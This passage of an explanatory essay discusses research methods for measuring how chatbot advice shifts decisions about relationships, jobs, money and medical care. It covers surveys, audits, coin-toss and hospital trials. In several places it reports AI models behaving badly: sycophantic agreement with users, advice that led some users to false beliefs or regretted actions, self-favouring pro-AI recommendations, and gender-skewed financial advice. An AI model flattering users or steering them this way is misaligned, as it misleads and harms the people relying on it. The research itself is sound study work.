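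One model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. In tests against human ratings, the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That standard is fairly loose on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate case as mild would also meet it.

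Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Severe risks involving value judgements and actions were each rarer, but above 0.01%. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

The researchers found signs that a user had already acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some of these people had ended relationships or moved away because of what they believed, and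 most still expressed the belief rather than regret.

Sharma and colleagues treat these rates as a likely lower bound, because people can act on advice without coming back to say so and may not recognise a mistake for years. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed someone who asked for advice on Monday and reported the result in a new conversation on Friday.

However, the rates aren't a lower bound on the number of decisions that AI changed, because somebody who writes "I left him" after a long conversation about leaving might have left anyway. The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes many changed decisions. For example, a woman who leaves a violent husband because a chatbot helped her see the danger has acted in line with her values, so she would count towards a shift in the divorce rate but not towards the 0.018%.

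Trends in transcripts are hard to interpret too. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because people had begun to rely on Claude more, because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to disclose their troubles.

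### Asking people directly

A survey can start from people facing a decision instead of from conversations. Ideally it uses a probability sample, in which everybody in the population has a known chance of selection, for example by picking home addresses at random. The Rutgers panel is much larger than most such surveys, but its members volunteered. People who have confided in ChatGPT about an affair may be less willing to hand over their conversations, and recruiting more volunteers would not correct for their absence.

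A modest probability sample is enough to measure exposure. If 2,500 married people take part and 5% say they asked an AI during the past year whether to end their marriage, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. The wording matters more than the sample size. "Have you ever used AI for personal advice?" would also count people who asked for gift ideas. A better questionnaire first asks whether the person seriously considered ending their marriage in the past 12 months, and then whom or what they consulted, from a list that includes AI, friends, relatives, lawyers and search engines. This gives the share who asked an AI among people facing the decision, and some idea of what AI is replacing. Surveying only one spouse will miss cases where the other consulted a chatbot.

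The same survey would provide very little information about people who divorced, because at an annual risk of about 1.2%, only 30 of the 2,500 would have divorced in the past year. A researcher could find more by sampling from court records, but it would be easy to misread the result as evidence that AI advice causes divorce. In the divorce example, couples who ask an AI account for 26% of all divorces even if the advice has no effect, because they were already at higher risk. If the advice raises their risk by a tenth, their share rises to about 28%.

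### Why people can't report the effect themselves

Most people who are asked whether AI changed their decision don't know, because they can't observe what they would have decided without its advice any more than a researcher can.

Suppose one spouse in each of 1,000 couples asks an AI for advice, and 60 of the couples would have divorced without it. The advice leads 16 other couples to divorce and keeps 10 of the 60 together, so 66 divorce in total. A researcher interviews one person from each of the 66. If all 16 who divorced because of the advice say that AI influenced them, and so do 25 of the 50 who would have divorced anyway, the researcher counts 41 divorces influenced by AI, although the net increase is 6. The survey misses the 10 couples who stayed together because it includes only divorced people.

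Faulty memory also makes survey answers less accurate. People forget brief conversations, and they may remember asking a chatbot before making a decision when they actually asked afterwards, for reassurance. Dated conversation records can show which came first, if the person agrees to share them.

Pride and blame can bias people's answers in either direction. Some people would be embarrassed to admit that they consulted ChatGPT about their marriage, while others may like to present themselves as early adopters. A person who regrets a decision has a reason to blame the chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues report remarks such as "you made me do stupid things." A person who is happy with the decision may prefer to take the credit. Satisfaction with the conversation is also a poor guide, since users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

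Researchers can reduce embarrassment with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "I asked an AI whether to end my relationship". The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people who asked, without any individual having to admit it. But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If the counts have a variance of about 1, estimating a 5% share to within 2 percentage points takes about 19,000 people in each half, whereas a direct question would need fewer than 500 people in all. The method also can't show what people would have decided without the AI, because it only measures whether they asked.

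### Interviewing the same people before and after

A better design records what people intend before they get any advice. In the first interview, the researcher asks married people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they are to separate within a year. Every month or two after that, the researcher repeats the question and asks where they have sought advice. The researcher then compares people who started with similar intentions and later did or didn't ask an AI, so nobody has to judge whether AI influenced them.

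Changes in intention are also easier to detect than divorces. Under the same assumptions as before, about 1,000 couples in a panel of 20,000 would ask an AI in a year, and about 60 of those would divorce even without the advice. An increase of 6 would be smaller than the chance variation in that count, which is about 8. But if changes in people's answers between interviews have a standard deviation of about 20 points on the 100-point scale, a comparison of 1,000 people who asked with 1,000 who didn't could detect an average difference of about 2.5 points. However, people don't always act on their intentions, so a rise of 2.5 points doesn't mean that 2.5 more couples in every 100 will separate.

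To find out who acted, the researcher has to keep following people or link their answers, with permission, to court or payroll records. Linking is safer because people who separate often move house and become harder to re-interview. If they drop out more often than couples who stay together, the survey will undercount divorces. Panel members could also share their conversations, as the Rutgers participants did, so that the researcher has each person's intention, the advice they received and the outcome.

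Even with these combined records, researchers can't tell whether the person would have acted anyway. Suppose a woman rates her chance of separating at 10 in March, discovers in April that her husband is having an affair, asks a chatbot what to do that evening, and rates her chance at 70 in May. The affair prompted both the question and the change of mind. Monthly interviews leave less time for such events between ratings, and asking about major events helps when people are willing to disclose them. But people tend to seek advice when something has changed, and only a trial that randomly assigns the advice people get fully removes this problem.

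## Testing which way the advice leans

Measuring which way the advice leans before looking at outcomes gives researchers a prediction that the outcomes can contradict. Without that prediction, someone could attribute any change in the divorce rate to AI, explaining a rise by chatbots telling people to leave and a fall by chatbots sending couples to counselling. In the Chinese hospital trial, for example, the chatbot's frequent warnings about medication implied that prescriptions would fall, so a rise would have been hard to attribute to the advice.

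Predicting the direction also reduces false alarms. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm was 64%. Half of false alarms are in the wrong direction, so counting only results in the predicted direction lowers the chance to about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). Predictions about several decisions are less likely to all come true by chance than a single prediction. If models tend to advise people to stay in a marriage but leave a job, divorces should fall and resignations should rise, and any rival explanation has to account for both.

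The lean suggests the sign of d in ΔR = e × d. It doesn't give the size of d, because people may ignore the advice.

### How an audit works

An audit puts the same questions to chatbots and to people, and compares what they recommend:

1. Collect questions that real people wrote, in their own words and with their own details.
2. Put each question to several models, including the ones most people use, and repeat it, because a model's answers vary.
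3. Code each answer as "leave", "stay" or "no recommendation", and have people check a sample of the codes.
4. Code human advice on the same questions in the same way. The lean is the share of AI answers that recommend leaving minus the share of human answers that do.
5. Change one detail of the question, such as the person's sex or whether they have children, and repeat the test.

Collecting more questions improves the estimate more than repeating the same ones. Suppose a model recommends leaving in 35% of cases and almost always gives the same answer to the same question. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, however often the researcher repeats them. With 10,000 questions, it is about 1 point.

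Many answers contain no recommendation. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT shouldn't answer questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help people think them through, according to Vice's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check*. By contrast, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) includes a test question in which a parent of two asks whether to try couples therapy or separate, and it counts a reply of "only you can decide" as a failure.

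An audit of direction needs a separate count of replies that make no recommendation. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) used a five-point scale from "no" to "yes", with "need more information" in the middle. A model that says "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest has the same average on this scale as one that always answers "need more information". A reply without a recommendation can still lean, for instance by listing five reasons to leave and two to stay, so it helps to count the arguments too.

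A model's answers to single questions can also differ from the advice it gives in conversation. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the researchers asked the model directly how to split the £97, and all 20 times it gave everything to charity. But in live chats with participants, it suggested donating far less, about the same amount as human advisers did. An audit should therefore include whole conversations, either real or with a researcher or another model playing the user.

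Changing one detail at a time requires a control, because a model's answers can also change after edits that shouldn't matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of answers. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. A controlled test uses two altered versions of each question, one with the new detail and one with a harmless rewording of about the same length, and checks whether the new detail has the larger effect.

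The direction of the changes matters as well. If 149 answers in 1,000 change, 75 towards leaving and 74 towards staying, the changes almost cancel out. If all 149 change towards leaving, the advice shifts about 15 percentage points towards leaving.

### Chatbots compared with a relationship forum

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) suggests that AI models recommend leaving a partner less often than other advisers do, despite the fear that chatbots break up couples. The paper covers 11,565 posts written on Reddit's relationship-advice forum between October 2025 and January 2026. For each post, it compares the highest-voted substantial comment with answers from four models.

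The main measure, a "leave ratio", is the number of expressions such as "leave", "divorce" and "break up", divided by the total number of those and expressions such as "stay", "communicate" and "couples therapy". The ratio was 0.58 for the Reddit comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top commenter called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model's reply included a question about whether she had tried talking openly about her feelings.

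The gap between the forum and the models was larger on posts where commenters agreed most. In 153 posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments used language about leaving, often because the post described controlling behaviour or infidelity. The top comments on these posts had a leave ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.34 to 0.57 for the models. The models' caution is therefore unlikely to be explained by uncertainty about the situation.

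Counting words is crude because "Don't leave him yet" adds to the leave count, and a ratio of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of answers recommended leaving. The direction of the difference between human and AI answers is more reliable than its size. Two people independently compared 50 pairs of human and AI answers, and in all 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which answer leaned more towards leaving.

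The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Van Nuenen chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek's v3.2 partly because they were cheap to run. None came from Anthropic, and stronger models may answer differently. Even among these four, DeepSeek's leave ratio was twice Ministral's. In a test on 500 posts, telling the models to reply like a forum member closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave, so a company could change the lean by changing a chatbot's instructions.

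The comparison also doesn't refute the press accounts of chatbots encouraging divorce, because those describe people who talked to a chatbot for weeks, while each model in the audit was given a single post. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) looked at real conversations about break-ups and concluded that the advice put people at risk of harm, especially those leaving violent partners. An audit needs to code safety separately, because advice to leave a violent partner can be right but still dangerous without a plan for leaving safely.

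### How the benchmark can reverse the result

Reddit users upvote blunt, confident comments. Van Nuenen chose the forum because such strong norms make differences easy to measure, and expects advice from friends and relatives to be less extreme. A model can therefore recommend leaving less often than Reddit users do but still more often than a friend would.

Suppose that models recommend leaving in 35% of cases, Reddit commenters in 60%, friends in 30% and counsellors in 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how the same AI answers can lean 25 points towards staying or 25 points towards leaving:

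| Human benchmark | Recommends leaving | Lean of AI advice (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit commenters | 60% | 25 points towards staying |
| Friends | 30% | 5 points towards leaving |
| Counsellors | 10% | 25 points towards leaving |

The right benchmark is the advice users would otherwise have received. If 70% would have asked friends, who recommend leaving in 30% of cases, 20% counsellors (10%) and 10% Reddit (60%), the human average is 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 29%. An AI that recommends leaving in 35% of cases therefore leans 6 points towards leaving. Surveys can provide rough weights by asking people where else they seek advice. For users who would have asked nobody, the AI's advice should instead be compared with what they were already inclined to do.

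Judging advice by professional standards can also change the verdict. Cahyono and Subramanian scored five models on principles from counselling psychology, which discourage telling clients what to do. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lowest, partly because it told users to leave clearly abusive relationships, which Reddit commenters would probably have approved of.

A forum's votes also don't show which advice is best. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank answers to posts on a self-discipline forum without knowing who wrote them. These raters placed answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted comments. Departing from Reddit's advice is therefore not necessarily a mistake, though the study measured how good the advice was, not which way it leaned.

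In an experiment by Maier and colleagues that used ordinary participants as the human advisers, 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the other person was doing or planning, compared with 47% of the human ones. This agrees with earlier evidence that models are more sycophantic than people, though Maier and colleagues criticise that evidence because its human advice came mostly from Reddit, where arguing is normal.

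### Careers, studies and moving

A lean towards staying in relationships may not extend to other decisions. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's problems. Each model chose between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o, one of the three, had already labelled each option with the main value behind it. All three chose options based on exploration and growth more readily than ones based on kindness and connection. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged, so the order explains little of the result.

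This seems to conflict with the models' reluctance to recommend leaving a partner. One possible reason is that the format forces a choice, so the models can't suggest a conversation or a counsellor instead. A couple can also grow by working on their marriage, so choosing growth doesn't necessarily mean choosing to leave. The study also has no human benchmark. If the people who wrote the posts, or their friends, would have chosen growth just as often, the models' preference would not change what anybody does.

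Models often recommend AI itself when asked for advice about work, study or investment. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas. A later version of the study, first released in January 2026, tests 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of fields of study and start-up ideas, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

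These percentages also lack a human benchmark, and a careers adviser in 2026 might recommend AI just as often. The questions were short requests for the best or most promising options "right now", which may favour whatever is fashionable. Someone who said they liked working with animals and disliked computers would presumably get a different list.

The team's salary tests are stronger evidence of bias, because official records give the correct answers. Models estimated the pay for 2,004 jobs in US government files, half of them in AI and half in closely matched work outside AI. They overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In pairs of similar jobs, changing only the title to the AI one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes award,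 by 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

If students act on such answers, more of them will choose AI degrees than otherwise would. But newspapers, universities and employers also promote AI, so a rise in enrolment would be weak evidence that chatbots caused it. A researcher could also ask applicants what they expect AI jobs to pay, and check whether those who consulted a chatbot overestimate the pay by more than those who didn't.

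### Following financial advice for a lifetime

Small differences in advice can add up over many years. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, measured this by simulating people who do what a chatbot tells them from age 22 until they die. About 1,000 American adults first wrote questions describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. The simulation then repeated the following steps for each year of life:

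1. Take a simulated person with a given age, income, job status and savings.
2. Pick a question from a survey respondent in a similar position, and replace the figures in it with the simulated person's.
3. Put the question to GPT-5.2, and use a second model to turn the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Draw random changes in income, employment and investment returns, and update the person's savings for the next year.

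In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 with no savings asked for "slow gain". The advice amounted to saving $6,633 that year and putting $5,633 of it into diversified share funds.

Following the advice would lead most people to save more and hold more shares than they do now. A third of the respondents owned no shares, but over 99% of the simulated people eventually did. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but nearly all the simulated people had passed that amount by age 30. The simulated people put only 2% to 3% of their wealth into individual stocks, and about as little into assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

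Which way the advice seems to lean also depends on the benchmark. Advice that looks bold compared with most people's actual investments looks cautious compared with a standard economic model, in which people would put more into shares between the ages of 25 and 45 and spend more in retirement.

Researchers could check the simulation's predictions against surveys of household wealth. Share ownership should spread among people who ask chatbots about money, and the proportion of their wealth in shares should decline after about age 45. Any change would be slow, because the advice mostly concerned new savings rather than money people had already invested. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice, and Choukhmane and colleagues leave open how closely real people would follow it.

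Men and women got different advice. When the simulation used only questions written by women, the average share of wealth in risky assets was 3.5 percentage points lower than with men's questions, and wealth at 60 was about 4% lower. The gap could exist because women asked different questions or because the model treated women differently. To separate these explanations, the team took the 83% of questions that didn't mention the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman", chosen at random.

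| Source of the difference | Effect on share of wealth in risky assets |
|---|---|
| A woman wrote the question, whatever the label | −0.92 points |
| The label says "woman", whoever wrote the question | −0.54 points |
| Both together | −1.46 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from the questions and just over a third from the model. The total is smaller than 3.5 points at least partly because the test excluded questions that already stated a gender, where the gap was larger. The general sensitivity to wording that Yang and colleagues found is unlikely to explain the result, because the two labels differ by a single word and the test measures direction.

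Researchers who audited the advice with their own questions would have missed most of this difference and could have misjudged the advice as a whole. When the team replaced people's questions with a detailed question of its own, the share of recommended saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 15%, and the advice on retirement spending came closer to economic theory.

### Telling a lean from sycophancy

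A consistent lean pushes everybody in the same direction and moves the average, while sycophancy pushes people towards whatever they already favoured. An audit can measure both by asking each question twice, once as a user who wants to leave and once as a user who wants to stay. Suppose the model recommends leaving in 50% of answers to the user who wants to leave and 20% of answers to the user who wants to stay. The 30-point gap measures how far the advice follows the user. The average, 35%, can be compared with human advice to measure the consistent lean.

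People also tell each other what they want to hear, so the gap needs a human benchmark too. If human advisers recommended leaving in 45% and 35% of cases, their gap would be 10 points and their average 40%. Compared with them, the model would lean 5 points towards staying, and its gap would be 20 points larger.

Cahyono and Subramanian ran a version of this test on 100 questions about break-ups, jobs, children, moving and investments. After the first answer, they replied with either "I want to do it. Agree with me" or "I don't want to do it. Agree with me". Most models moved towards the stated preference, but o4-mini barely changed its answers. These models are now old, and the demand to agree is blunter than what most users write. However, Anthropic's measurements show that sycophancy persists in real chats about relationships.

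Sycophancy and a bias towards staying would look different in population data. For example, two towns might each have 1,000 people who ask an AI whether to leave their jobs. Without the advice, 80% of those leaning towards leaving would go, and so would 10% of those leaning towards staying. Advice biased towards staying might lower both figures by 5 points, while sycophantic advice might raise the first by 5 points and lower the second by 5.

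| People who leave their jobs | Without AI advice | With a lean towards staying | With sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A: 700 leaning towards leaving, 300 towards staying | 590 | 540 | 610 |
| Town B: 300 leaning towards leaving, 700 towards staying | 310 | 260 | 290 |
| Both towns | 900 | 800 | 900 |

The lean lowers the total from 900 to 800 and leaves the gap between the towns at 280. Sycophancy widens the gap to 320 but doesn't change the total, so a researcher with only national figures would detect the lean and miss the sycophancy.

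The total stays at 900 only because the two towns balance each other. Most people who ask a chatbot whether to resign may want to, as in Town A. Sycophancy would then raise the national number of resignations, and the official figures would look the same as if the advice leaned towards leaving. Researchers could tell the two apart only with the audit's results or a record of what people wanted before they asked.

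## Experiments that follow people from advice to action

An audit can show which way chatbots' advice leans, but not how much it changes what people do. To measure that, a researcher can randomly assign recommendations and follow up with everyone later. This can be done even for a decision like leaving a partner. Thousands of people have let a coin toss make such a choice for them, though few would let a researcher make it.

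### Quitting a job on the toss of a coin

In January 2013 Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website for people who were struggling to make a decision. The experiment, which Levitt (2016) describes in *Heads or Tails*, worked as follows:

1. Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and estimated how likely they were to make the change.
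2. The site tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long.
3. Two months and six months later, the visitors received surveys asking whether they had made the change.
4. About 30% of visitors also named a friend or relative, who received surveys too.

Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. Because the coin was random, comparing people who got heads with people who got tails shows the coin's effect, provided both groups answered the surveys equally often and equally honestly.

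On decisions that independent raters considered important, heads raised the share of people who reported making the change by 11 percentage points after two months. On less important ones, such as going on a diet or getting a tattoo, it raised the share by 36 points. The effect also varied among the important decisions:

| Question | Answers after two months | Effect of heads (points) | 95% confidence interval |
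|---|---|---|---|
| Should I quit my job? | 1,362 | +5.9 | 1.6 to 10.2 |
| Should I break up? | 917 | +16.7 | 10.8 to 22.6 |
| Should I go back to school? | 751 | +11.9 | 6.0 to 17.8 |
| Should I move? | 479 | +0.4 | −6.3 to 7.1 |

These are the effects of a coin toss, which was unrelated to anyone's partner or employer and came with no reasons. A chatbot's reasons could make its advice more persuasive, or less so if the person finds them weak.

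The second survey helps show whether the coin caused extra changes or only made people change sooner. Across all questions, the effect of heads fell from 25 points at two months to 21 at six, so some of the early changes were ones people would have made later anyway. On important questions the effect stayed at 11 points, which suggests that most of those extra changes would not otherwise have happened within six months.

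*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020), the journal version, reports that after two months, half of the people told to make a change (heads) had done so, compared with a quarter of those told not to (tails). The experiment could not show whether heads prompted changes, tails prevented them, or both. That would have required a third group with no coin toss. The same problem would arise in a trial that compared a chatbot recommending break-ups with one recommending patience.

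Levitt's volunteers were also unusual. Many had heard about the site from his podcast or blog, all of them were willing to consult a coin, and the site was meant for people who were undecided. When visitors said they were very likely or very unlikely to make the change, the site told them they seemed to have made up their minds and let them leave. A coin toss would presumably have much less effect on people who aren't undecided, such as happily married couples.

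The other weakness is that the study relies on participants to report their own decisions. Among those who hadn't named a friend, only 58% completed any follow-up survey. Levitt used the friends' answers to check whether people who followed the coin were more likely to respond. On important decisions, 86% of participants completed the two-month survey when their friend's answers implied that they had followed the coin, compared with 80% when the answers implied that they hadn't. Levitt estimates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the measured effect, which would reduce it from 11 points to about 9. At two months, participants also claimed to have followed the coin slightly more often than their friends reported (61% against 58%), but not at six months.

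The experiment suggests a way to turn an audit's result into a predicted effect. Let L be the lean towards leaving, and let F be the difference in behaviour between people told to leave and people told to stay. Then the average effect on people who ask is

d = L × F

In the invented example, the AI leans 6 points towards leaving. If F is the coin's effect on break-ups, then d = 0.06 × 0.167 = 0.01, or one additional break-up for every 100 people who ask. This assumes that every adviser recommends either leaving or staying, and that a recommendation has the same effect whether it comes from a chatbot, a friend or a coin. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the formula shows why a trial needs fewer people if it randomises the recommendation itself. If about 40% of people would break up anyway, a trial needs about 140 people per arm to detect the recommendation's effect of 16.7 points, but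 nearly 40,000 per arm to detect a d of 1 point.

Levitt's volunteers knew the advice was random and had agreed to take part. Secretly telling half of a chatbot's users to leave their partners would be indefensible. A researcher could instead recruit undecided volunteers, explain the experiment, and randomly choose whether the chatbot gives each of them the best case for leaving or for staying.

### When people say they followed the advice

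Levitt asked people whether they had, for example, quit their job, a question that means the same thing whichever way the coin fell. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, the main question was whether people had followed the chatbot's advice, and the answer depends on what that advice was.

Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight versions discussed the chosen topic, with different instructions about safety, practical suggestions and the use of personal details. In the ninth, the control, people talked about their hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, a much higher rate than in Levitt's study.

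The main figure, 75.6%, is less striking because 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot made suggestions in the hobby conversations too, about 0.4 per exchange.

The gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect on decisions, because the two groups were reporting on different advice. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people to apply for another job, and 756 of them do. Another 1,000 similar people talk with it about gardening instead, and 700 of them apply for another job. Then 75.6% of the first group followed the advice, but the advice raised the number of applicants by only 56. To measure that effect, the researcher has to ask both groups whether they have applied for another job.

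The comparison among the eight advice groups is cleaner, since all of them discussed personal problems. Giving the chatbot access to people's personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The instructions about safety and practicality made no clear difference. But the 4-point rise might not mean that more people acted differently because of the advice, since a chatbot with access to someone's details may be better at suggesting what they already plan to do. People were also more likely to follow advice they had found surprising. This is weak evidence that some of the advice changed what they did, since people are less likely to have been planning something that surprised them.

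The researchers used AI models to rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes, and the rate didn't clearly fall as the stakes rose. Of those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. But most people raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the trial contains little evidence about decisions like divorce. The trial also used an extra filter, which ordinary chatbots may not have, to block potentially harmful replies.

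Taking advice didn't make people happier. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, and two to three weeks later there was no detectable difference. People who said they had followed advice about a personal problem felt better, but so did people who had followed advice about hobbies, so the improvement may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions.

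Levitt found, by contrast, that people whose coin toss came up in favor of an important change were happier six months later. The effect wasn't clear after two months, which suggests that two to three weeks is too soon to judge a major decision. The six-month result also means that an increase in resignations or break-ups wouldn't necessarily be harmful.

### From a chatbot's warnings to hospital records

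The hospital trial by Chen and colleagues avoided the problems of self-report, because the main outcomes came from medical records that the hospital kept for every visit. It took place in Sichuan Province in June and early July 2025. The team first chose 117 of the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors at random. Half of the online bookings with those doctors, again chosen at random, came with a link to a medical chatbot, on average about a day before the appointment. This produced three groups:

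| Patient offered the chatbot? | Doctor saw other patients who were offered it? | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5,828 |
| No | Yes | 5,838 |
| No | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of the offer among patients of the same doctors. Comparing the last two shows whether doctors who saw patients who had AI advice began to treat their other patients differently.

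The chatbot's lean towards tests and away from medication came mostly from its own suggestions. Patients mentioned general medication in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot mentioned it in 59% of its replies. For tests, the figures were 9% and 58%. The team later sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each recommended tests without reservation in at least 92% of mentions. For medication, the share ranged from 10% to 56%, so another chatbot would probably have leaned the same way, but perhaps less strongly.

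The records changed in the direction of the advice. The offer lowered prescriptions by 4.6 percentage points and raised testing by 2.7 points from about 23% of visits. Prescriptions fell by 2.2 points for traditional Chinese medicine and 1.5 points for antibiotics, both of which the chatbot had warned against especially often.

A fall of 4.6 percentage points across 5,828 visits means about 268 fewer visits with a prescription. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the visits, so if all 268 were among them, the prescription rate fell by 27 points for users. On the same assumption, the 2.7-point rise in testing means about 157 more visits with a test, or a 16-point rise for users.

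An effect of 27 points is surprisingly large for such short conversations. Patients sent an average of about 1.2 messages per conversation (1,192 messages across the 956 conversations that the team could analyse). Some of the effect may have come from the invitation itself, for example if it prompted patients who never opened the chatbot to think about their symptoms before the appointment. In that case, the 27-point estimate would be too high.

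The trial also randomised access to the chatbot, not the direction of its advice. Doctors might have ordered more tests for patients who had become better informed by any means, for instance to protect themselves from complaints. Chen and colleagues consider this less likely, because the changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own research and largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. A firmer test would randomly assign patients to a more cautious or a less cautious chatbot. Researchers could do this with existing models, which differ widely on medication.

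The team found no spillover to patients without the chatbot, whose outcomes were similar whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had been offered it. When the trial ended, the difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared at once. But patients had used the chatbot before only about 9% of online bookings with the first group of doctors. If half of a doctor's patients arrived with AI advice, the doctor might well change how they treat everybody, and a trial with so little exposure can't rule that out.

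The effect on patients may have lasted longer. Between October and December 2025, patients who had been offered the chatbot in June were still 1.6 percentage points more likely than others to have a test when they visited the hospital, although the evidence for this difference is weak. They were as likely as others to get a prescription.

The trial also shows how a survey can mislead. Only 13% of patients answered a questionnaire after their visit. Among them, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Yet the hospital's records showed no meaningful difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests they had been prescribed. A researcher with only the survey might have concluded that the chatbot made patients less likely to follow their doctors' advice.

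### When the advice and the behaviour don't match

In the hospital, someone reading the chatbot's replies would have correctly predicted the direction of the change. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, they would have predicted the wrong direction, because sycophantic chats narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings.

Each participant faced ten of the 30 tasks, and for each one had no chat, a chat with an ordinary model, or a chat with a version told to be more sycophantic. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less than the ordinary model did, but didn't widen it compared with no chat. The average result is more certain than the result for any single task. Even by a loose standard of significance, the ordinary model's effect was unclear in 19 tasks. It narrowed the gap in ten and widened it in one.

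Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts. Several results support this. On tasks with a correct answer, people were more accurate after talking to the AI. Choices moved closer together when the AI stated more facts, and among people who used AI at least weekly, who presumably know better how it tends to respond. The hospital result may have been different because a patient in rural Sichuan is unlikely to know that chatbots are more cautious about medicines than about tests, and so can't correct for it.

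Maier and colleagues found no detectable effect of advice on charitable donations, even though participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisers. The comparison with human advice was imperfect, since only 64% of the participants who talked to a person believed that they had. Leaving out the others didn't change the result for donations.

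AI advice can also become more persuasive without people rating the AI more highly. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three similarly promising shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't, and people moved further towards the AI's ranking. But they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

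### Why the experiments disagree

Many of the differences come from what the researchers measured, when they measured it and how much was at stake.

| Experiment | Decision | Time from advice to measurement | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | Job, relationship, diet and others | Two and six months | The participant, with checks from friends |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Whatever the chatbot suggested | Two to three weeks | The participant |
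| Chen and colleagues | Prescriptions and tests | About a day | Hospital records |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic tasks | Minutes | Choices in the experiment |
| Maier and colleagues | Splitting a possible £97 prize | Minutes | Choices in the experiment |
| Rahman and colleagues | Ranking three shares | Minutes | Choices in the experiment |

The UK trial and the donation experiment measured different things, so their results can seem to contradict each other. If Maier and colleagues had asked participants whether they had followed the advice, many would probably have said yes, because the AI adapted its suggestions to what people wanted. The experiment could still have found no effect on the amounts they gave.

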